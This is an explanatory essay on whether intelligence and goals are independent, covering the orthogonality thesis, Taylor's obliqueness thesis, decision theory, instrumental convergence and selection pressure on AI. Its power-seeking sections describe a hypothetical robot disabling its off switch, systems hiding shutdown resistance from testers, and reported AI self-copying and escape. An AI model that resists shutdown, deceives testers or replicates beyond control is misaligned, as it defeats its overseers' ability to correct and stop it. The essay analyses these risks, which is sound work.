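The orthogonality thesis also doesn't make morality a matter of taste. On Yudkowsky's account, a paperclip maker considers only how many paperclips each action will produce. It therefore isn't disagreeing with us about what is right, and we can't learn anything about right and wrong by watching it. To accept this, a moral realist has to give up only the idea that moral knowledge must motivate every mind that has it.

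Even if the objection were sound, intelligent machines might still not be safe for people. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is simply to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on this would turn as much matter as it could into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains.

Some positions fall between the thesis and its opposite. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals over time. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but would always settle in the same place if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that it could settle in a limited number of places, in which case designers would need to choose a starting goal that leads to a good one.

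### From what is possible to what is likely

Critics also complain about the name. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, so "the orthogonality thesis" sounds like a claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Read that way, it seems to support the argument that an intelligent machine will almost certainly have a bad goal, because only a tiny share of possible goals would be good for people and intelligence does nothing to favour them. This argument treats building an AI as drawing a goal at random. Nearly all the strings of letters a keyboard can produce are gibberish, but people mostly type words because they choose what to type.

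Bostrom's main conclusion is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. The thesis supports his warning that we can't assume a superintelligent machine will share the values people associate with wisdom. He also thinks a machine that cares only about digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that depends on how people build machines and doesn't follow from the thesis. Armstrong's weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what goals an agent could have, is ambiguous. He seems to mean that few combinations are impossible, but a reader could easily take him to mean that no goal is much more likely than another.

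Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so showing that intelligent machines tend to have certain goals, because developers choose those goals or because competition removes the others, does not refute it. The possibility of a bad combination matters in practice because it means designers can't rely on a machine's intelligence to correct a badly chosen goal. Armstrong thinks this warning is most of what the thesis offers designers.

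### The thesis and the five senses of "separate"

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and motivation are separate in only one of the five senses, free combination. It does not imply that the two are uncorrelated in any actual population. Armstrong's arguments make free combination hard to deny if intelligence is defined as skill at finding ways to achieve goals.

Whether intelligence and motivation can change independently depends on the system's design. The simulated animal that opened boxes had separate settings for foresight and reward. But Armstrong notes that neural networks and humans have no separate place for a goal, and he avoids claiming that intelligence and goals vary freely over time. Making the paperclip maker in Alice's example more intelligent might also change its goal indirectly, because it might only then see what it could gain by changing that goal.

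The orthogonality thesis allows intelligence to be more useful for some goals than for others. A machine whose goal is to count the grains of sand in a bucket soon gains nothing from more intelligence, while one whose goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible can keep using better methods.

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a machine's goals are harder to identify from its behaviour. An observer could rule out some explanations of that behaviour if certain goals were impossible at certain levels of intelligence, but the thesis leaves nearly all those explanations open.

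## Whether thinking well requires particular values

The orthogonality thesis treats a mind and a goal as separate parts that could be combined in almost any way. Some critics disagree because they think an agent's thinking depends partly on its values. If they are right, replacing an agent's values would damage its intelligence, and its values would change if it became more intelligent.

### What a mind has to ignore

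Many of these critics start from the frame problem, which is the question of how a program can deal efficiently with facts that an action leaves unchanged. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it first. When a robot paints a table, the table stays where it is and the chairs keep their colour. A program that reasons by strict logic can't assume this without rules such as "painting the table does not move it". With 50 possible actions and 200 facts to track, it might need 10,000 of these rules.

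The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned this into a wider problem with a story about robots and a bomb. A robot needs to rescue its spare battery from a room where a bomb is about to explode. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of an action before acting. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, picking out thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

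Checking whether something is irrelevant also takes time, so an agent needs a way to notice what matters without first considering everything else. This wider problem of relevance is the one that bears on motivation.

*The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) argues that evolved motives help give a general-purpose mind problems to solve and a way to tell when it has solved them. The paper replies to evolutionary psychologists who hold that the mind consists mostly of specialised mechanisms. One argument for their view is that a purely general-purpose mind would have no particular problem to solve and no test of success. Chiappe and MacDonald accept this about a mind with no built-in goals. But a hungry child has a goal, so out of everything it could do, it picks things likely to bring food, including things that worked before,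 and it knows it has succeeded when the hunger stops.

Hunger makes a child want food, but it doesn't determine how the child gets it. The child can cry for a parent, copy someone else, find food by accident or make a plan. Chiappe and MacDonald describe an experiment in which Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string. Some ravens soon worked out that they could pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot and pull again. Ravens have wanted meat since ancient times, but the ancestors of these birds had never faced this problem.

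A motive such as hunger determines what counts as success, while memory and learning help the agent choose which cupboard to look in. If hunger leaves the method open, the same general ability can also serve a wish for safety or status, which Chiappe and MacDonald include among the evolved motives. Their theory requires an agent to want something, but it gives no reason why a good problem-solver couldn't want something else.

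### Heylighen's argument

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, that an evolved animal's knowledge and values are inseparable. He argues that values guide an animal's perception and reasoning at every step. He borrows the term "vicarious selectors" from the psychologist Donald Campbell for inherited mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a dislike of bitter tastes makes an animal spit out a berry before its poison can kill the animal. The dislike is also a prediction that the berry would make the animal ill. Similarly, an animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and mostly neglect the background.

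He then considers an agent with only a final goal and a neutral picture of the world. It would have to work out how each possible sequence of actions affects the goal. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, has 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model choosing among all possible 500-word answers from a vocabulary of 10,000 words would face 10^2000 answers, more than any computer could ever compare.

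Problem-solvers usually narrow their options with heuristics, or rules of thumb. Heylighen objects that most heuristics suit only one kind of problem. The main general one is hill-climbing, which means taking whichever next step looks best. Hill-climbing requires a way to judge whether a step leads in the right direction, which he regards as a value system.

He argues that language models avoid the problem because they learn to continue human writing in plausible ways, and so absorb what people consider relevant and acceptable. He therefore thinks the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. If someone asked a language model for the best way to mass-produce paperclips, he says, there would be zero chance of it suggesting human flesh as a raw material.

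### Some values or these values

Chess, Heylighen's own example, is a good test of this argument. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point to programs that learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human. They did so without examining 10^88 sequences and without hunger, fear or a sense of decency to guide them.

Suppose such a program looks six moves ahead. It would have 729 million sequences to examine if it considered all 30 options at each move, but only 729 if it had learned to pick out the three most promising. This learned preference is a value in Heylighen's sense, since it makes the program favour some positions over others. But the program acquired it by practising for a final goal that its trainers chose. If they had rewarded it for getting checkmated, the same learning method would have taught it to favour different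 moves. Learned heuristics can therefore narrow the search while the final goal remains arbitrary.

Heylighen could answer that chess has fixed rules and allows unlimited practice, while a machine with a strange goal in the real world can't start again after each failure. It has to learn what is relevant some other way, and human writing is the obvious source. This is a reasonable answer, but experience gained in pursuing one goal is often useful for another. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, attend to the same parts of a lock. A machine that has learned from people what matters in manufacturing could use that knowledge to make medicines, paperclips or weapons.

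Heylighen himself expects some people to ask language models for bomb-making instructions or a blackmail note. He also imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He wants developers to train models to refuse such requests and avoid such plans. This training would hardly be necessary if a sense of what is relevant always came with good values. People also write about disreputable plans, in thrillers for example, so his figure of zero is too low.

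Language models may not have escaped the original frame problem either. *ProRAC* (2025) tested several of them on reasoning about actions and links their typical errors to the frame problem and two related problems: working out an action's indirect effects and listing everything that must be true for the action to succeed. Newer models may do better, but absorbing human values apparently wasn't enough for the models it tested to keep track of what an action changes.

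Heylighen also argues that a machine could never remove every obstacle to its goal, because the list of obstacles is endless and the remedies interfere with each other. For instance, replacing wood with metal to stop termites leads to rust. This is true, so no agent can pursue a goal perfectly. But engineers build bridges without listing everything that could go wrong, and a machine could likewise make a great many paperclips without removing every obstacle.

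The part of his argument that survives is that any capable agent needs many local preferences that it acts on without consulting its final goal. The thirst penalty in the simulated grid worlds was one of these. Getting better at chess partly means coming to prefer some positions to others, which could be called either an improvement in skill or a change in what the player wants along the way. An experimenter could not raise a player's skill while keeping all its preferences fixed, including these, but could do it while keeping only the wish to win fixed.

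Ma and Narayanan make motivation part of the definition of intelligence, together with prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They include it because a system that only predicts doesn't rank outcomes as good or bad, and so has nothing to aim for. They argue that ranking outcomes requires grounding, meaning that an agent's symbols must correspond consistently to things outside them, but doesn't require a body.

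Ma and Narayanan disagree with theories that root intelligence in the struggle to stay alive. They see survival as just one long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and think another difficult goal in a rich digital environment could also give rise to intelligence. They imagine a program on the internet that pursues any goal a person gives it, such as earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The program might sell software, compare what each product earns and do more of whatever pays best.

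Under this proposal, intelligence without any motivation is impossible by definition, but the motivation could be almost anything. The only restriction is that the goal and the environment must be complex enough to require intelligence. An agent whose only task was to press a button might never learn to think. This restriction limits how an intelligent agent could develop, but it doesn't limit the goals someone could give the agent later.

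### When learning changes what a goal means

A chess program can keep the same goal as it improves because the rules define checkmate exactly. Most goals contain words like "happy", "safe" or "paperclip", and an agent's understanding of such words changes as it learns.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, uses this as one of her main arguments for what she calls the obliqueness thesis. The name extends Bostrom's geometric metaphor, in which "orthogonal" values would stay the same as intelligence increased, while "diagonal" values would become the same in all highly intelligent agents. Taylor thinks values are in between, so that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without giving every agent the same ones. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values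 that thought doesn't change.

Suppose a machine's goal is to collect as much jade as possible. It then learns, as chemists did in the nineteenth century, that people use the name for two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. It can dig at only one of three sites, which hold the following amounts in kilograms:

| Site | Nephrite | Jadeite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
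| C | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Before the machine knew the difference between nephrite and jadeite, it would have dug at B. Now it should dig at A if its goal was really nephrite, at C if it was really jadeite, and at B if either will do.

The machine has always counted both minerals as jade, but that doesn't settle whether it should continue. When people learned that jade was two minerals, they kept the name for both. But a collector who learns that some of their gold is pyrite, or fool's gold, stops counting the pyrite, and we say they made a mistake. The machine's original goal may not indicate which case this resembles, because the machine didn't know there was anything to decide when it acquired the goal. Any choice it makes now adds something to the goal.

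Taylor expects intelligent agents in general to face the same difficulty as the chimpanzee that had never distinguished grooming from affection. An old goal is hard to translate when new concepts do more than add detail to old ones, as often happens in major scientific advances. Any translation between Newton's physics and Einstein's, for example, distorts something. Choosing the least distorting translation requires choosing how to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks that choice looks more like a preference than a matter of reason.

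Her other reasons don't depend on changing concepts. One is that simple agents can't have fully consistent preferences, because working them out takes too much computation. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Starting with tea, he would pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to get the tea back. A cleverer agent would be more likely to notice that it was losing money and change its preferences, so intelligence affects at least the form of its values.

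Taylor also appeals to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. As the method runs, its probabilities become more consistent with each other, but for statements that no proof can ever settle, they can end up at many different numbers. Taylor argues that if we added statements about how good various outcomes are, the method would keep revising their probabilities too, and no part of it would be a fixed set of values.

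Human beings seem to fit her description. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a blog post by the AI company Conjecture, describes a person who wants to build a tool and finds it hard to consider a colleague's practical questions fairly, because he likes the idea and it is his own. The post treats this as a sign that people's beliefs and values are entangled from the start, and doubts that bias is just noise in a system that otherwise keeps them separate. It adds that people can, with effort, separate the two for a particular decision. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and an engineer might be able to build an agent with much more of it than people have.

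Taylor rejects full convergence partly because the standard theory of rational choice leaves goals open. A consistent paperclip maker breaks none of its rules, and such an agent seems possible to her. She thinks anyone who claims that all intelligent agents would come to agree needs to argue for it. Still, she guesses that values would nearly converge, putting them only about 3 degrees from the diagonal, which represents full convergence. She admits that it isn't clear what the angle would measure, and one critic prefers 60 degrees.

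The usual reply is that none of this refutes the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent agent that has learned about the two minerals could still want either or both. Taylor mainly argues against the strong form, which holds that an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own, so she and the defenders of the weak form could both be right. Another reply is that someone may yet find a general method for carrying goals over from old concepts to new ones, and that the lack of one so far is weak evidence that none exists. Taylor says that a satisfactory method would change her mind.

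How much her argument matters probably depends on the goal. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi is unlikely to discover that "pi" refers to two different things, though it might have to decide what counts as having computed a digit. A machine whose goal is for people to flourish would constantly have to make decisions like the one about jade. So her argument is strong against the idea that one could make any agent more intelligent without changing its goal, but much weaker against the idea that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal.

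### Beliefs that can stand in for desires

Yudkowsky defended the strong form by asking what we would do if aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip. Taylor points out that this replaces a strange desire with a strange belief, and the behaviour is the same. The same exchange is possible in ordinary decisions. A homeowner who will pay up to $1,000 for fire insurance may think that a fire has a 1% chance of happening and would be as bad as losing $100,000, or that it has a 2% chance and would be as bad as losing $50,000.

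Orthodox decision theory treats beliefs and desires separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, its rule is essentially to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. Each possible result of an option has a probability, which represents belief, and a desirability, which represents value. The option's expected desirability is found by multiplying these two numbers for each result and adding up the products. If an agent's preferences determined both the probabilities and the desirabilities, we could work out its beliefs and its values separately.

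In one version of expected utility theory, what anything is worth to an agent always depends partly on the agent's beliefs. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains this version, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and Ethan Bolker put into mathematical form. An agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", by how much it would welcome learning that they were true. Every proposition can come true in more than one way. A swimmer might or might not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. The desirability of the swim is the average desirability of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each is given that the swim takes place.

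Bolker proved exactly how far the two sets of numbers can vary while the agent's ranking stays the same. Let P be the probability of a proposition and U its desirability, on a scale where 0 means no better or worse than learning nothing. Then the following numbers represent the same preferences:

P′ = P × (1 + cU)

U′ = aU / (1 + cU)

Here a is any positive number, and c is any number that keeps 1 + cU above zero for every proposition.

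Suppose Ana is waiting to hear whether her employer will raise her pay, cut it or leave it unchanged. The table gives two descriptions of her, and setting c = 0.5 and a = 1.5 turns the first into the second.

| News | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 1 |
| No change | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Cut | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −3 |
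| Raise or no change | 75% | 0.33 | 87.5% | 0.43 |
| Raise or cut | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| No change or cut | 75% | −0.33 | 62.5% | −0.6 |

In the first description, Ana thinks a raise and a cut are equally likely and cares equally about both. In the second, she thinks a raise is three times as likely but minds a cut three times as much. Both descriptions give the same ranking of all six pieces of news, so we can't tell from her preferences whether she is an even-tempered person with neutral expectations or an optimist who dreads a cut.

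Ana is perfectly consistent in both descriptions, so this ambiguity, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, doesn't depend on doubts about how well she reasons.

The ambiguity has limits. With c = 0.5, any prospect with a desirability of −2 or lower would get a probability of zero or less, so c must be smaller if Ana has preferences about anything that bad. If the best and worst things she can imagine have desirabilities of 100 and −100, c has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The probability of a raise can then vary only between 24.75% and 25.25%, while the probability of the worst thing could be anything from almost zero to almost double the original figure. If there is no limit to how good or bad things can be, c must be zero and the probabilities are fixed.

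The statistician Leonard Savage's older framework seems to remove the ambiguity. Savage supposed that people can rank every act that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. We can therefore offer Ana a choice between winning a prize if her pay goes up and winning the same prize if it goes down. If she thinks a raise is three times as likely as a cut, she will bet on the raise, and if she thinks the two are equally likely, she won't care which bet she gets.

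But Savage's method requires preferences about acts that the agent may consider impossible. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, a post comparing the two frameworks, gives the example of an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's framework doesn't require preferences about such acts, but this leaves it with less information for working out the agent's probabilities. According to the post, one can make up for this by using the agent's judgements about which of two things is more likely as extra evidence.

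Savage's method also assumes that the prize is worth the same to Ana whether she gets a raise or a pay cut. But she may need a $100 prize more after a cut. Suppose she doesn't care which bet she gets. If $100 is worth the same to her either way, she thinks a raise and a cut are equally likely. If it is worth three times as much after a cut, she must think a raise is three times as likely. These are the two descriptions in the table. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *State-Dependent Utilities*, show that the problem is general: Savage's theory gives a unique probability only after we have chosen which outcomes to treat as constant, and different choices can give different probabilities.

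Taylor uses this exchange between beliefs and desires as an argument for obliqueness. Beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, so if beliefs and values are partly interchangeable, it would be odd for values to stay fixed. She considers this weaker than the argument from consistency, and it is fairly weak. Bolker's result is about how much an outsider can infer from an agent's preferences. A program could still store its probabilities and desirabilities in separate files, and a programmer could edit either one.

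For an agent that doesn't store beliefs and values separately, the ambiguity affects what it would mean to improve its beliefs and leave its values alone. Suppose raises and cuts are in fact equally likely, and we correct Ana's beliefs accordingly. If the first description was right, she already believed this and nothing changes. If the second was right, she now thinks a cut is twice as likely as she did before, and she still minds a cut three times as much as she welcomes a raise. The desirability of "raise or cut" falls from 0 to −1, so she now hopes to hear that her pay will stay the same, whereas before she didn't mind whether it changed.

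## Whether a drive for power comes from intelligence or from selection

A desire for power is the motive people most often fear in an intelligent machine. Some think this desire evolved in certain animals and that machines lack it. Others think power is useful for so many purposes that any agent able to plan will seek it. A third view is that the desire will appear wherever agents compete to be copied, even if no one intended it.

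Power here means control over things that help with many goals, such as money, energy, allies or continued operation. Dominance is narrower, since it means power over others.

### Clever animals that do not fight for rank

The best-known argument that the drive for power is separate from intelligence is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American blog post by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They compare intelligence to horns and claws, which help an animal survive without making it want to dominate others. They think humans confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because our ancestors were often violent primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank. Natural selection gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive, but it did not shape machines, so they argue that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals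 people set.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

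The claim about female elephants holds up for at least one wild population. In 2017 Shermin de Silva and colleagues tried several ways of ranking female Asian elephants and found no hierarchy. Female African savannah elephants do have one, based largely on age. The researchers linked the difference to food, which was more plentiful and reliable where the Asian elephants lived. Nobody thinks African elephants are much cleverer, so the comparison supports the view that dominance can vary when intelligence doesn't. But it points to living conditions as the cause more than to hormones.

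Testosterone clearly affects male elephants. During periods called musth, their testosterone rises sharply and they become much more aggressive, so the same animal, with the same brain, wants different things. The link is weak in people. Shawn Geniole and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.05 between testosterone and aggression in a 2020 meta-analysis. The orangutan example is also weak evidence. Orangutans live mostly alone and have few others to dominate, so we can't tell whether they lack the desire or the opportunity.

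So the animals show that the desire to dominate can change while intelligence stays about the same. Zador and LeCun's argument also requires that greater intelligence would leave the desire unchanged. Comparing species can't show that, because no two species differ only in intelligence. Orangutans, for instance, also differ from chimpanzees in group life, diet and mating.

LeCun later repeated the argument as Meta's AI chief. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he wrote that the drive to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence", and that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. The second point proves little, because the smartest person would rarely be the boss even if intelligence helped. In a company of 1,000 people, someone five times as likely as the average employee to get the job would still have only a 1 in 200 chance.

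LeCun expects machines to surpass humans in every field but humans to stay in charge. His reason is that people will design AI to be like a brilliant staff member with no wish to dominate. He thinks a machine will seek power only if someone gives it that drive. This could happen by accident, since language models learn from the writing of people who have the drive.

### Power as a means to other ends

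People often seek power without any love of it. Someone who wants a cleaner river may run for mayor because mayors can stop factories from polluting it. The same reasoning lies behind Bostrom's claim, known as instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would often share instrumental ones. His list of these shared goals includes preserving oneself, acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's final goal unchanged. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that AI systems will have a strong drive to preserve themselves unless their makers prevent it. The word "drive" is misleading, because Omohundro means something an agent could work out by reasoning.

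Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver as many cups of coffee as possible, and it delivers ten a day. Its owners will switch it off after two days. It could disable the switch, but doing so would take the whole first day. It chooses whichever option yields more cups over the days it can foresee.

| Days planned ahead | Cups if it leaves the switch alone | Cups if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
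| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 |

A robot that plans four or more days ahead disables the switch. Its final goal is the same in every row, and nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Intelligence can therefore change how an agent treats power while its final goal stays fixed. So LeCun's argument doesn't settle the question, even if he is right that intelligence doesn't create a drive.

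The designers could make disabling the switch count as a loss of 15 cups. A robot that plans four days ahead would then leave the switch alone, but one that plans five days ahead would still disable it. A strict ban would work better, as long as the robot couldn't find another way to stay on.

Whether a robot seeks power also depends on its goal and circumstances. A robot that wants to deliver just one cup has no use for a third day, although it might take extra precautions to make sure the cup arrives. A robot might also leave the switch alone if it expected its owners to catch and scrap it. A more capable robot in that position could seek power because it would be more likely to succeed, even if it planned no further ahead.

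### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan. They defined a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible sets of rewards.

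Suppose a machine cares only about which final state it ends up in. It can shut down, which leads to one state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we draw the rewards of all four states at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be the highest, so staying on is better for three-quarters of possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of the three states is worth 0.75 on average, while shutting down is worth 0.5. With 99 states to choose from instead of three, staying on would be better for 99% of goals.

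The theorem doesn't depend on the range the rewards are drawn from. If we assign any four different rewards to the four states in all 24 orders, staying on is better in 18 of them. More generally, if one choice leaves open all the options the other does, or an equivalent set, it is at least as good in at least half of the arrangements.

The original proof requires an agent that always finds the best plan and knows the state of its world. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many less perfect ways of making decisions. A more serious limit is that the theorem only shows that a tendency to keep options open is common among possible goals. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, so the theorem doesn't establish how common the tendency is among the goals that training produces.

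The count also depends on what a goal can be about. In the example, the machine's goals concern only where it ends up. A goal could instead concern the machine's own conduct, such as stopping when told to, but the four final states don't represent goals of that kind. Keeping options open also doesn't have to mean controlling anyone. A traveller who buys a refundable ticket gains power in Turner's sense without taking any from other passengers.

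Boudry doubts that the argument applies to machines. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he writes that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *What Does AI Want?*, he explains that people use the word "goal" both for an animal's lasting drives, which are tied to a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, and for a computer program's narrow targets, which depend on the situation. The program does nothing unless asked. He adds an argument from the engineer Eric Drexler that many AI systems are loose collections of models that start up for brief tasks and then stop, so no single lasting agent exists.

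This is a good objection to the assumption that every intelligent machine has a lifelong ambition. But the coffee robot needed only a target that lasted longer than three days, not a sense of self. A system made of short-lived models could also follow a long plan, as a company can while its staff come and go. A commenter on Boudry's post replied that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and that this period is growing quickly.

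### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection acts on machines. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ, the differences must affect how many offspring or copies they leave, and those offspring or copies must inherit the differences. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers copy and extend the successful ones, and new versions keep many features of the old.

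Hendrycks then argued that natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or between animals that can return favours, and he doubted that these would exist between people and much more capable machines. He expected companies and governments to hand over decisions to whichever AI agents worked best, and expected those agents to be deceptive and eager for power.

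Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, so most breeds are friendly. The conditions can hold no matter who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich think selfishness is the usual result only when selection is blind, and that AI development is closer to domestication, in which people control reproduction. GPT-4, for instance, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

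They also note that AI developers borrow ideas from rivals and redesign large parts of a system at once, while animals mostly inherit small variations from their parents. So even if AI systems evolve in some sense, the process may differ greatly from the one that shaped animals.

Competition between companies doesn't necessarily change this, because customers and regulators influence which products succeed. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. In a summary of *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry adds that even hostile governments would not want machines that pursued their own aims and refused orders.

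Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated machines could be dangerous. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many more uses and its designers often can't explain how it works. But they argue that breeders didn't understand genetics either, and their selection still wasn't blind. They do mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

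The potatoes weaken the reply because they show that breeders who control reproduction don't necessarily control every trait that results. Tryon selected rats for their maze scores and may have unintentionally bred rats that were calmer in mazes. A company that selects AI agents for finishing difficult tasks might similarly favour persistent agents, some of which might treat a safety rule as an obstacle.

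Selection could also favour machines that hide their goals. Boudry and Friederich object that such a machine must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They are right, but planning could supply the first selfish behaviour. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidate systems resist shutdown, and that five of those 10 hide it during tests. If the testers remove every system that visibly resists, 995 remain. The share that resists has fallen by about half, but all five that still resist are deceptive. Boudry and Friederich note that for this to be a gradual evolutionary process, deception and selfishness would have to increase over many generations without the designers stopping them.

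### The dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon, and they want people to keep complete control of its reproduction. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, such AI could evolve much faster than animals, because it could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design without waiting for useful mutations.

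Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but replied that it was further away than they suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare failures. A simple calculation supports this. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Ten million uses after release would produce about 100 failures.

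Their other main argument is that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, but copies that escaped human control could start to evolve if they varied and passed on their differences.

Suppose 100 escaped programs each make one copy a week, and defenders then delete half of the total. The population stays at 100. Now suppose one of the 100 is a variant that is harder to find, so defenders delete only 30% of its kind each week. After 14 weeks the variant has about 111 members, compared with 99 of the others. It has become common because it is hard to find, even if none of these programs can plan or wants to survive.

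In his answer, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree about the worst case. He still denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth has false eyes on its wings because they helped its ancestors survive, but he thinks a released model's future doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, because if a misleading answer pleases users or testers, the developer may keep the model and build the next one from it. People still do the selecting, but they may select for deception without noticing.

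Judging how close we are to the ecosystem scenario depends partly on measurement. Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a repeatable way to decide when a system can evolve enough to require controls. They would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that can't copy itself might gain that ability once someone connects it to the right tools.

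### Telling a drive from a plan

Zador and LeCun agree with Hendrycks that natural selection can create a drive for power. They disagree about whether machines will face that kind of selection. Instrumental convergence doesn't require any such drive, so it predicts different behaviour in some situations:

| Situation | If the machine has a drive for power | If power is only part of a plan |
|---|---|---|
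| It can plan further ahead, but its goal is the same | It wants power about as much as before, but may get it more skilfully | It may start to seek power |
| Switching it off would serve its goal | It may still resist | It accepts |
| More resources would not help with its goal | It may still want them | It stops acquiring them |

For example, the coffee robot's owners could offer to replace it with a machine that delivers twice as many cups. If the robot only wants people to get coffee, it should let its owners switch it off. If it resists, it may have a drive to survive, but it might also doubt the offer or want to deliver the coffee personally. The experimenter would have to rule out these other explanations before attributing the resistance to a survival drive.

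A machine can also have both motives. *Instrumental succession* argues that much speculation about AI wrongly assumes it will behave like a living organism. Comparing the two columns is one way to check that assumption.

### Whether selection favours wanting intelligence itself

The philosopher Nick Land makes a stronger claim than Hendrycks. He thinks selection turns useful means, such as survival and resources, into ends. Intelligence improves all the other means, so he expects advanced agents to want more intelligence above everything else. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the website LessWrong, defends a version of this. Its argument goes roughly as follows:

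1. Agents that improve themselves will compete, and some will survive better than others.
2. Becoming more intelligent changes the concepts an agent uses, so an agent with a narrow goal must keep translating that goal into new concepts.
3. This translation uses resources that a rival could spend on growth.
4. An agent that values intelligence and keeping its options open wants what it needs anyway, so it wastes less.
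5. Over time, agents of this kind will displace the others.

The essay also cites human history as weak evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Evolution gave people a wish for status and an urge to explore the next valley, and they now study abstract mathematics and map the early universe. But people still want sugar and sex, as the essay acknowledges. The essay doesn't claim that the winners would be kind to humans.

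In the comments, a reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very clever. The reader suggested that small programs that copied themselves quickly and took useful parts from each other might likewise beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

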